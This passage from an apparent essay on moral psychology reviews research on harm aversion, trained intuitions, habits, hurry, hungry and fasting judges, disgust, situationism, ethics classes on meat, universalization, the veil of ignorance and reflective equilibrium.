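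The difference arose after shocks, when people were more likely to abandon their first choice if the stranger would receive the shock than if they would receive it themselves, whichever transition had occurred. After a safe outcome, whom they were choosing for made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that people paid less attention when choosing for the stranger, because inattention should have made them less responsive to shocks. They also took about as long to decide for the stranger as for themselves, and rated shocks to the stranger as just as unpleasant as shocks to themselves. The evidence of model-based choice was about equally strong in both conditions, so people seem to have kept planning and added a quick reaction to harming someone else.

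This quick reaction did no harm in the experiment. Simulated players that were purely model-free or purely model-based led to about the same number of shocks. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would still react this way if it meant more pain for the stranger.

The team also found that participants who more strongly rejected harming one innocent person to help several others tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), which supports Crockett and Cushman. Another finding does not support them. Participants had rated the wrongness of 23 violent acts, some of which would feel worse to perform and some of which would cause more suffering. If model-free learning produces an aversion to acts as such, the more model-free people should have cared more about how an act would feel to perform. Instead, people who switched more after harming the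 stranger cared more about how much suffering an act caused. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that this is because a model-free learner in their task had to react to recent outcomes. They may be right, but if so, the task is a poor test of why people dislike acts that have no bad outcome.

The participants were also adults who already believed that shocking strangers was bad. They learned in about 45 minutes which pictures led to shocks, whereas the girl in the example has to learn not to hit. The experiment shows how people might apply an aversion to harm in an unfamiliar setting, but not how they acquire it.

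People may also learn differently when they are trying to help someone rather than avoid hurting them. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults played a game in which they earned money for themselves or for an anonymous person. Players who planned ahead earned more. When playing for the other person, people planned less and showed less model-free learning, and they earned an average of 624 points, compared with 662 for themselves. The difference in planning was smaller among people who gave more weight to others' interests when dividing resources.

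These results seem to reflect a reluctance to make an effort for a stranger. Lockwood's team had considered that explanation for their own findings and thought it unlikely. Both teams could be right if hurting someone provokes a reaction that failing to earn them money doesn't. But the games also differed in whether planning improved the results, so a fair comparison would need the same game with shocks in one version and money in the other.

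### Railton's lawyer and Greene's rats

If experience trains people's intuitions, the intuitions may be better than their speed suggests. The philosopher Peter Railton argued this in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He imagined a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. A feeling she can't explain prompts her to drop her usual detached style and speak from the heart. She does, and wins. The feeling leads her to break a habit, and it comes from years of dealing with people in and out of court, so it is neither innate nor a reflex.

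Railton drew on research showing that humans and other mammals learn emotional responses through flexible systems that keep adjusting to new evidence. He also doubted that people simply recoil from pushing. In one of his stories, a passenger can save himself and a busload of others only by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist who is about to board with a bomb. When Railton surveyed people informally, most approved of the push. Greene answered that people may still feel reluctant to push but find the reluctance easy to override in that situation.

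Greene agrees with much of this, and says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. But he distinguishes how flexibly people acquire an intuition from how flexibly they can use it. Years of varied experience may have shaped someone's horror at pushing a man off a bridge, but she can't switch it off when the circumstances are unusual.

He argues that a trained intuition is reliable only if two conditions hold. First, the examples someone learns from must be representative of the cases where she will use the intuition. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare her for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Similarly, a language model may behave well only in situations like those in its training. Second, the feedback must reward the right things, because a fishing instructor who doesn't know which fish are worth catching will train people to catch the wrong ones.

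Greene thinks moral intuitions meet these conditions fairly well in everyday life within a group, where people who lie or steal soon learn how others feel about it. Intuitions meet them less well in conflicts between groups, because each group rewards its members for sharing its views. Nichols notes that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. An Mbuti child could learn this distinction perfectly without getting feedback from the people who lose their property.

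Greene also changes the ending of Railton's story. In his version, the defendant is an innocent man from a disadvantaged minority, and a prosecutor who is even better at reading the jury gets him convicted by quietly appealing to their prejudices. Both lawyers' well-trained intuitions are about what moves a jury, and they are equally useful for good and bad ends.

Experience can also correct a prejudice. Railton suggests that many Americans came to accept same-sex marriage through sympathy with gay relatives, friends and colleagues who had come out. Greene accepts this, but observes that gay children are born into families hostile to gay people, whereas a racist white couple won't unexpectedly have a black child. If he is right, racist white people are much less likely to have the kind of experience Railton describes.

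Greene returns to the well-fed rat at the lever to discuss philosophers' dilemmas, and imagines three rats that can talk. The first says it presses from duty, and the second says any rat of good character would press. The third notices that pressing does nobody any good. She still feels she ought to press, and knows such feelings are usually worth following, but she decides this one is misleading her and stops. Greene thinks people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are like the first two rats, because they trust a feeling they acquired in a world where pushing people rarely saves lives.

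The comparison with the rat is open to Berker's objection that science can't show which features of an act matter morally. Everyone agrees that a full rat has no use for the lever, but a deontologist thinks the reluctance to push is still justified when pushing would save five people. Greene's warning is stronger in disputes where people can see that their training was one-sided, as when a juror realizes that he learned to fear a group from people who had never met any of its members.

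### Habits that escape notice

That juror first has to notice what he has learned, and habits are hard to notice. In *Habitual Ethics?* (2022), Sylvie Delacroix argues that nobody has a habit until it has escaped their awareness, at least for a moment. Someone who makes herself jog at seven every morning has formed the habit only when she finds herself outside in her running clothes and then remembers that she has a video call in five minutes.

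In Delacroix's account, people can still examine a habit after they have formed it, as many did with shaking hands during the pandemic. She separates habits that stay flexible enough to adapt to new circumstances or aims from those that have become rigid. A doctor's habit of reassuring patients, for example, may serve them well for years. If the habit stays flexible, the doctor will notice when a patient wants the bad news, but a doctor whose habit has become rigid may reassure that patient too and never learn that he wanted something else.

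Habits shared by a whole group are especially hard to notice. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Simon Blackburn mentions professions in which secrecy or misguided loyalty spreads from member to member. A newcomer learns by practice, as Aristotle said, but his colleagues reward him for keeping quiet, and none of them has a competing habit that would make him stop and think.

Delacroix is also concerned about technologies that track what people do, find patterns they haven't noticed, and use those patterns to shape their habits. She raises the possibility that people who depend on such systems will lose the ability to change their habits. Dewey's account suggests one way this could happen. If an app learns what people usually want and offers it before they look for it, they will meet fewer of the obstacles that would have made them deliberate.

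## Passing states of mind: hurry, hunger, mood and disgust

Habits take weeks or years to form, but hurry can change what someone does in the next few minutes. In December 1970, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson had an assistant tell some students at Princeton Theological Seminary that they were late, then sent them past a man who seemed to need help. The idea came from the parable of the Good Samaritan. In it, a priest and a Levite, both religious officials, walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops and looks after him.

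In Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), each student had to record a short talk in the building next door. Some had just read the parable of the Good Samaritan and were going to talk about it, while others were going to talk about which jobs suit seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late and should hurry, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, the student passed a man sitting slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

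The researchers counted any offer of help, including telling someone in the next building about the man. They published percentages, but the numbers of students can be calculated from their average scores.

| Condition | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a hurry | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| In some hurry | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| In a great hurry | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Going to talk about the Good Samaritan | 19 | 10 (53%) |
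| Going to talk about jobs | 21 | 6 (29%) |

The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the famous 10% figure comes from one student out of ten. With a group that small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

The students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan helped nearly twice as often as the others. The difference could be due to chance, but 40 students are too few to rule out a useful effect, so the study doesn't prove that thinking about the parable makes no difference, as people often claim. Still, several students on their way to talk about the parable stepped over the man.

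### Failing to notice and deciding not to stop

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some said they hadn't realized this as they passed him. Darley and Batson concluded that these students had not seen the scene as calling for an ethical decision.

Others arrived looking anxious and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so Darley and Batson attributed their choice to conflict rather than callousness. Batson and other colleagues tested this in 1978. Hurried students usually stopped for a man in distress if they had heard that the experimenter hardly needed their results, but seldom if they had heard that he was counting on them. Students in the second group who didn't stop were responding to a reason, although perhaps giving it too much weight.

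### Judges before lunch

The best-known claim about hunger comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. The judges stopped twice a day to eat. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the next break. The researchers suggested that judges who are tired from making decisions choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals took an average of 5.2 minutes, and favourable rulings took 7.4.

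Journalists and lawyers came to call this the hungry judge effect, but a meal break also gives a judge rest and perhaps a better mood. When Danziger and colleagues compared the number of cases a judge had heard with the minutes that had passed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. Hunger should depend on the minutes, so this is evidence against hunger as the cause, but it is weak because the two measures rose together.

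In the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases wasn't random. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

A different objection comes from Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. He simulated a judge who never gets hungry or tired, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. With five minutes left, she would have time for only 12% of the cases that would end favourably and 46% of the others, because favourable rulings take longer. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the favourable share of the cases she can still finish is

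(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The judge's approval rate falls from 36% to 13% without any change in how she decides, because she leaves the long cases until after the break. This also raises the rate at the start of the next session. She has to guess which cases will be long, but Danziger's team say the judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the drop was only about 15%, and it came from how Danziger's team had trimmed and analysed their data.

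Two of the three original researchers later helped collect new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found that approval fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session across 804 rulings, although elsewhere they put the advantage of being heard early at up to 20 percentage points. The decline didn't depend on whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. The effect seems to be real, but at most about half as large as first reported.

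That is still a lot for a prisoner to lose by having his case heard late, and the public may lose too. Meier and colleagues estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, the extra refusals at the end of a session didn't prevent crime.

### Judges who fast

*Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) found that Muslim judges were more lenient when they fasted longer, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger itself made judges harsh. During Ramadan, they eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset. The paper compares longer fasts with shorter ones across roughly half a million criminal cases, using the fact that the length of the daily fast depends on the latitude and on the season in which Ramadan falls. With each extra hour of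 fasting, Muslim judges were about 10% more likely to acquit, a rise of 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India.

The comparison is good because courts in both countries assign cases to judges at random, subject to workload. The length of the fast had no effect on non-Muslim judges, and longer days in other months had no effect on Muslim judges. The extra acquittals also didn't look like mistakes. For each extra hour of fasting, higher courts were about 5% less likely to overturn a ruling on appeal, and defendants were no more likely to face a new criminal case later.

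A news report on the study, *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), mentions the ritual's idea of clemency as one possible cause and compares it to the spirit of Christmas. Ramadan also brings prayer and broken sleep, so the study can't isolate the effect of hunger, but it is evidence against the simple view that hunger makes judges harsher.

The result may be less certain than half a million cases would suggest. Wu (2026) reproduced it in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, and it held up under several changes to the analysis. But it was no longer statistically significant when Wu allowed for the possibility that cases decided in the same month resemble each other for other reasons.

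Researchers have made similar claims about judges' moods. Meier's team cite studies in which American judges were harsher after their college football team lost, on hot days, and after losing sleep when the clocks changed. The legal scholar Holger Spamann has disputed the findings on heat and sleep. Different moods may also push moral judgments in different directions. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe a 2012 experiment in which disgust made people less willing to approve of harming one person for the sake of others, while anger made them more willing. If that result holds up, it poses a problem for Greene's theory, which links emotion with deontological verdicts in particular. But findings about disgust from experiments of this kind have often proved unreliable.

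### Disgust and the bitter drink

Disgust is a good way to test whether a feeling alone can change a moral judgment, because a disgusting smell has nothing to do with right and wrong, whereas anger usually involves the thought that someone has behaved badly. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and found that they condemned characters more harshly in stories containing that word. Simone Schnall and her colleagues reported similar effects in 2008, using a foul smell among other methods.

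The largest effect came from a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, and asked how wrong acts such as shoplifting, taking bribes or eating one's dead dog were. People who drank the tonic gave much harsher ratings than those who drank water, by 1.09 standard deviations, and than those who drank punch, by 1.22.

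Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies that tried to disgust people before or during a moral judgment. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced it to −0.01. They argue that even 0.11 is probably too high, because many of the experiments changed more than people's level of disgust.

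They had found the strongest effects for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink still needed its own test. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of the experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. The average effects were much smaller than the original ones and compatible with zero. In one analysis, people given the bitter drink judged more harshly than those given water but not more harshly than those given punch, although disgust should have produced both differences.

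People who are easily disgusted in general, not just in a passing moment, tend to condemn more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality* (2023), Donner, Azaad and colleagues pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's judgments. This doesn't show that disgust causes harsher judgments. Landy and Goodwin point out that people who judge others severely may notice more unwashed bodies and dog mess, and that political conservatism may contribute to both disgust and severity.

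These results count against the idea that any passing revulsion can become a moral judgment. They do little to weaken Hume's claim, which was about what people feel when they consider the act itself. In Nichols's example of a dinner guest who spits in his water glass, the act itself causes the disgust, and that disgust may still strengthen the rule against it.

### The situationist challenge

Aristotle thought that a person acts justly, in the full sense, only when the act comes from a firm character. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used experiments like Darley and Batson's to argue that few people have one. Harman thought we explain what people do by their character because we overlook their circumstances, and he doubted that character traits, as we ordinarily understand them, exist at all. Doris's version, usually called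 situationism, runs roughly as follows:

1. If many people had a robust trait such as compassion, they would act compassionately across most situations that call for it, even when there are small obstacles.
2. In experiments, small differences in circumstances have a large influence on who acts compassionately.
3. So few people have robust traits of this kind.
4. Virtue ethics assumes that people have such traits or can realistically acquire them.
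5. So virtue ethics rests on a doubtful psychology.

Doris accepted that people have narrower traits. A boy may be reliably honest in exams but not at games. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported that schoolchildren who were honest in one situation were not much more likely than others to be honest in a different one, with an average correlation of about 0.23.

Some of the evidence for the second premise now looks weaker. Doris emphasized a 1972 study in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a woman pick up some papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Later attempts to replicate this result mostly failed. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments support the premise better. In his best-known version, about two-thirds of the volunteers kept giving a man what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue.

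### Replies from virtue ethics

A follower of Aristotle can accept that few people have robust virtues, since Aristotle thought so too. One student in a great hurry did stop, and perhaps he was the compassionate one. This defends virtue as an ideal. But if hardly anyone is virtuous, we can't explain most people's good behaviour by their virtues, and it becomes doubtful whether ordinary moral education can produce virtue.

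Virtue also includes practical wisdom, the ability to judge what matters most in the circumstances. On this view, compassion isn't a fixed habit of stopping for everyone, and a wise person might keep an urgent appointment. The 1978 experiment partly supports this reply, because its students considered how much the experimenter needed them. But the seminary students were only going to record a talk of three to five minutes, and it takes a few seconds to ask a groaning man if he is all right. The reply also fails for the students who didn't see that he might need help, because noticing this is part of practical wisdom.

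The psychologist Seymour Epstein and others have argued that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of ability. If a person's behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of r, averages over two separate sets of n occasions should have a correlation of

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and n = 9, R is about 0.73. A child's honesty over nine tests would therefore be a good guide to their honesty over nine more, even though one test is a poor guide to the next.

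A more basic limit of the seminary study is that researchers observed each student only once. Hurry may have made all the students less helpful without changing which of them was kindest. The personality questionnaires don't settle this, because they measured types of religious belief rather than compassion.

This is a good answer to Harman, because people can differ in stable ways even if circumstances strongly affect everyone. Doris can still reply that a virtue is supposed to hold on each occasion. A man who helps more often than his neighbours over a year may still walk past a seriously ill person when he is late for work, and few people would call his compassion firm.

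### What reasoning can do about an unnoticed state

Moral reasoning can't begin until someone sees that there is something to reason about. The students who didn't realize that the man might need help had no decision to think over. The judges did think about their cases, but the judges and other parole board members surveyed by Danziger's team were unaware that a case's place in the queue affected the ruling. A judge who looks back on one refusal will usually find a respectable reason for it, such as the prisoner's earlier convictions. Someone has to compare hundreds of rulings to see the pattern, as with the order effects on philosophers' verdicts.

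Noticing that a state of mind affects one's judgment may not be enough to correct for it. The judges Mehmood spoke to in Pakistan all agreed that "we are too lenient" during Ramadan, but if the figures on appeals are right, a judge who compensated by convicting more people would have made his rulings worse. A person also has to know which way the state of mind shifts their judgment, how far, and whether the result is a mistake.

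Another problem with a general resolution to be kinder or fairer is that people must remember it when they are distracted. The seminary study allows a rough comparison between reminding people of their values and changing their circumstances. The helping rate was 24 percentage points higher among students who had just read the parable than among the others, and 53 points higher among students with time to spare than among those in a great hurry. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that giving people a few spare minutes may increase helping more than reminding them of their values.

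A more specific resolution might work better, such as "If I see someone on the ground, I'll ask whether he's all right." The experiments on stereotypes by Gollwitzer's group suggest that such plans can take effect automatically. Someone who has made one doesn't need to realize she's in a hurry, as long as she notices the person on the ground.

Arranging circumstances in advance requires even less of a person at the time. Lyons-Padilla, summarising the seminary study for a Stanford research centre, expects that reducing time pressure would help most people notice others in need. Meier's team suggest compulsory breaks for judges. The legal scholar Nita Farahany points out in National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* that medicine and the military have already had to deal with the effects of exhaustion.

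Whether breaks would help judges depends on why their approval rates fall. If the cause is tiredness, more breaks should mean fewer unjustified refusals. If judges are only putting off long cases, as in Glöckner's simulation, breaks would change when prisoners get parole but not how many do. Hearing cases in random order would distribute the unfavorable slots more fairly among prisoners but would not reduce the number of those slots.

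Doris recommends the same approach in private life. If an attractive colleague invites you to dinner while your spouse is away, he advises declining rather than going and relying on your character to keep you faithful. A virtue ethicist can agree and call this practical wisdom, but it works only when people can see the situation coming. A seminary student can set out early for his talk, but he can't plan for an assistant who tells him he is already late.

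## Reasoning: arguments that change judgments and conduct

The seminary students passed the man in the doorway minutes after reading the parable. An argument may take longer than that to affect what people do. Testing this requires a record of conduct that doesn't rely on people's own reports, such as receipts from university restaurants.

### Fifty minutes on the ethics of meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argued that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from such farms.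 The other group had similar lessons on whether people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries.

Cokelet and Singer expected the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that ethics professors behave much like their colleagues.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 of the 1,143 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off chosen to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Many students seem to have bought meat slightly less often, and only one clearly switched to vegetarian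 food. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks, although the later data were sparse.

Students couldn't choose their topic, but the researchers didn't fully randomize the groups. They also sent every student a $10 voucher for one restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal. This is only weak evidence that the lesson had no effect, because 373 vouchers are too few to detect an effect of the size found in the receipts. The same change in the odds of buying meat would have raised the vegetarian share only from 10% to about 12%.

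The lesson on charity may even have backfired. Students who had taken it were less likely than the others to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries.

### Whether the argument did the work

All the teaching assistants who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians, and a third of their students watched the whole film. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel credited social influence most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger warned that another nudge might reverse the effect just as easily.

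Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. All 730 students in the new study read Rachels, but only about half saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The table shows the share of purchases in each study that contained meat.

| Group | All purchases, before and after | $4.99 or more, before and after |
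|---|---|---|
| First study, charity lesson | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| First study, meat lesson | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| Second study, students not on the courses | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |
| Second study, meat lesson without film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| Second study, meat lesson with film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |

The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 56% without it and from 35% to 51% with it. Purchases also fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson. Without the film, the fall was barely significant for all purchases (p = 0.047) and not significant for the larger ones.

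This makes it more likely that the reading and discussion were enough, but students in a discussion can also influence one another. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

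In the first study, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was also weak, at −0.13. We would expect a stronger correlation if the argument had changed conduct by changing beliefs. However, a few receipts per student are a poor measure of diet, which would weaken any correlation. Some students may already have held the belief and needed only a prompt to act on it.

The change may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Andrew Jalil's team, in which economics students learned how meat affects health and the climate. Meat's share of their purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to nearly its old level by the end of the academic year.

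### Professors of ethics

Even if 50 minutes of moral philosophy can change what students buy, professional ethicists seem to behave about as well as other philosophers. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, such as replying to students' emails, paying conference fees, giving blood and leaving dirty cups behind. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. Academic libraries were missing more of their ethics books (8.5% of those off the shelf) than of their other philosophy books (5.7%).

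Ethicists hold stricter views on meat than other professors. Among ethicists, 60% considered regularly eating mammals morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other subjects. Ethicists were somewhat more likely to say they never ate mammals, at 27%, compared with 20% and 14%.

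Studies elsewhere have found much the same, with meat as a partial exception. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, note that ethicists in German-speaking countries had stricter views on meat and reported eating less of it. Their own survey of Chinese professors found few differences between ethicists and others, but only 8% of the professors replied.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, saw such results as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral opinion and conduct. The classroom studies weaken that challenge, at least for meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors may keep behaving like the people around them even as their opinions change, whereas a class discussion can change what students think their peers do. Professors may also have already made,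 as students, any changes that philosophy would inspire. These professors weren't randomly assigned to ethics, so we don't know how they would have behaved if they had studied something else.

### "What if everyone did that?"

We can know that a lesson changed people's behaviour without knowing how they reasoned, so some researchers have tested particular ways of reasoning. One, which Kant made famous, is to act only on a principle that you could will as a universal law. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test because nobody would believe promises to repay if everyone in difficulty made false ones.

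*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, rather than if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, so the second question, taken too literally, forbids anyone to become one. The first question permits it, because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few want to.

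Their main example is a lake where 20 people are fishing on holiday. A new hook catches more fish. It does no harm if only a few people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to, out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only one using it.

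Suppose each person normally catches 10 fish a week and the hook raises that to 15.

| | Nobody else wants the hook | All 19 others want it |
|---|---|---|
| Total catch if nobody uses it | 200 | 200 |
| Total catch if only John uses it | 205 | 205 |
| Total catch if everyone who wants it uses it | 205 | 0 |
| Verdict from what will actually happen | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Verdict from universalizing | Acceptable | Wrong |

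Levine and colleagues turn this into a probability that someone will call John's act acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(n) is the total benefit if they all did. The value of τ sets how strongly the difference in benefit affects the judgment, and β sets how inclined the person is to disapprove in general. With τ = 0.02 and β = −1, the chance of approval is 75% when only John is interested and 5% when everyone is.

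In the experiment, approval fell from 76% to 44%. The drop was smaller than in this example because many people didn't universalize. In a later experiment, participants judged six versions of the story, each with a different number of interested people. 55% always approved and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which universal use would have destroyed the fishery.

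The participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a rule against the hook. The team tested this by telling every participant that the others had not used the hook out of loyalty to traditional methods. Approval of using the hook was 93% when any number of hooks would be harmless and 51% when too many would kill the fish, so people were considering the consequences as well as what others did.

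People's version of the test also differs from a common reading of Kant, under which an act is wrong if everyone doing it would defeat its purpose. In another story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. His business would survive without the fish, but approval of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted to use it too. People seem to count the harm to everyone. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* compares this to working out what everyone could agree to.

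Even children aged 4 to 11 were more likely to object to a boy taking a stone from a path if all the other children wanted one too. Most children who judged both versions gave the same answer to both, so the evidence for any one child is weak. The pattern also doesn't show whether any child or adult consciously went through the steps of the reasoning.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

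John Rawls proposed a different way to make people impartial. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position.

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the idea to single decisions. In the footbridge case, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5/6 chance of living if the bystander pushes the man and 1/6 if she doesn't. Participants who first considered what they would want from behind the veil were more likely than others to approve of the push when they then judged the ordinary case.

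The same happened with a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a choice of where to send a real donation. In the donation study, as Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) explains, people chose between charities that treat blindness in the United States and in India. Some first reasoned from behind the veil, where they had a one in three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two in three chance of being an Indian who would. This group was more likely to give $200 to the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues found that neither thinking about probabilities nor taking another person's perspective explained their results.

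Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support consequentialism. But the equal odds explain much of the result. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone will choose whatever helps the most people, as the economist John Harsanyi pointed out long before these experiments. Rawls didn't allow his choosers to assume equal chances, and he rejected utilitarianism. A deontologist can also object that the veil leaves out what matters on the footbridge, which is that the large man has a claim not to be used and hasn't agreed to any gamble. The exercise is more persuasive for the donation, where neither group of patients has a special claim on the money and the donor's nationality may be biasing the choice.

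Other instructions have the opposite effect. In the three experiments that Kara-Yakoubian reported, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski had 917 people in all judge 48 dilemmas. Some had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on intuition. Those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one.

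Extra time didn't explain the effect on norms, and in the third experiment, people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons showed no such increase. What people thought about seems to have mattered more than how much they thought, which may help explain why studies that only distract or hurry people have found so little. But the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, and norms may be easier to cite as reasons.

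### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who dominated the field before Haidt, thought moral development consisted of better reasoning. He asked children whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, and scored their justifications rather than their verdicts. A young child might say Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At later stages, people appeal to fair exchange, then the approval of others, then the law. At the fifth of Kohlberg's six stages they appeal to rights and a social contract, and at the sixth to universal principles. He thought hardly anyone reached the last stage without studying moral philosophy.

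Levine's findings suggest that Kohlberg underestimated children because he relied on what they could explain. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that he had built his stages of moral development from interviews with boys and undervalued reasoning about care and relationships. Later studies found little difference between men's and women's scores, but that doesn't settle whether an appeal to rights is more mature than an appeal to care.

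Haidt objected that stories like Heinz's supply obvious reasons, so children may have been defending verdicts they had already reached. Minozzi and Neblo (2015), in *Thrasymachus's Blush*, reply that a story about incest that nobody will ever discover is no more realistic than one about a stolen drug. They also argue that Haidt confuses how often reasoning causes judgments with how important it is, since a single episode of reasoning may change an intuition that then produces hundreds of judgments. This is a good reply to an argument from frequency, but it doesn't show that reasoning usually shapes our intuitions.

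### Making principles and judgments agree

Reasoning can also involve several judgments at once. In *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*, Saunders (2017) describes how his students respond when they approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man. Most see at least an apparent conflict. Some look for a difference that would justify both judgments, and others change one of them.

Rawls made this into a method. People start with the judgments they are most confident of, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever seems weaker when the two conflict. Any judgment or principle can be revised. He called the result reflective equilibrium. A student might adopt the principle that the right act is the one that saves the most lives, notice that it would let a surgeon kill one patient to give organs to five others, and then either restrict the principle or accept that the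 killing is permissible.

Critics worry that the method may only make people's prejudices consistent. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* points out that cognitive biases influence the intuitions Rawls used against utilitarianism. He tried to reduce the problem by setting aside judgments made when people are upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. This helps with hunger or self-interest, but not with the order effects on philosophers, who were presumably calm and had nothing to gain. The method can still use the experiments, because someone who learns that the order of the cases affected her verdict on the lever has reason to give it less weight.

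### Reasoning as a way to argue

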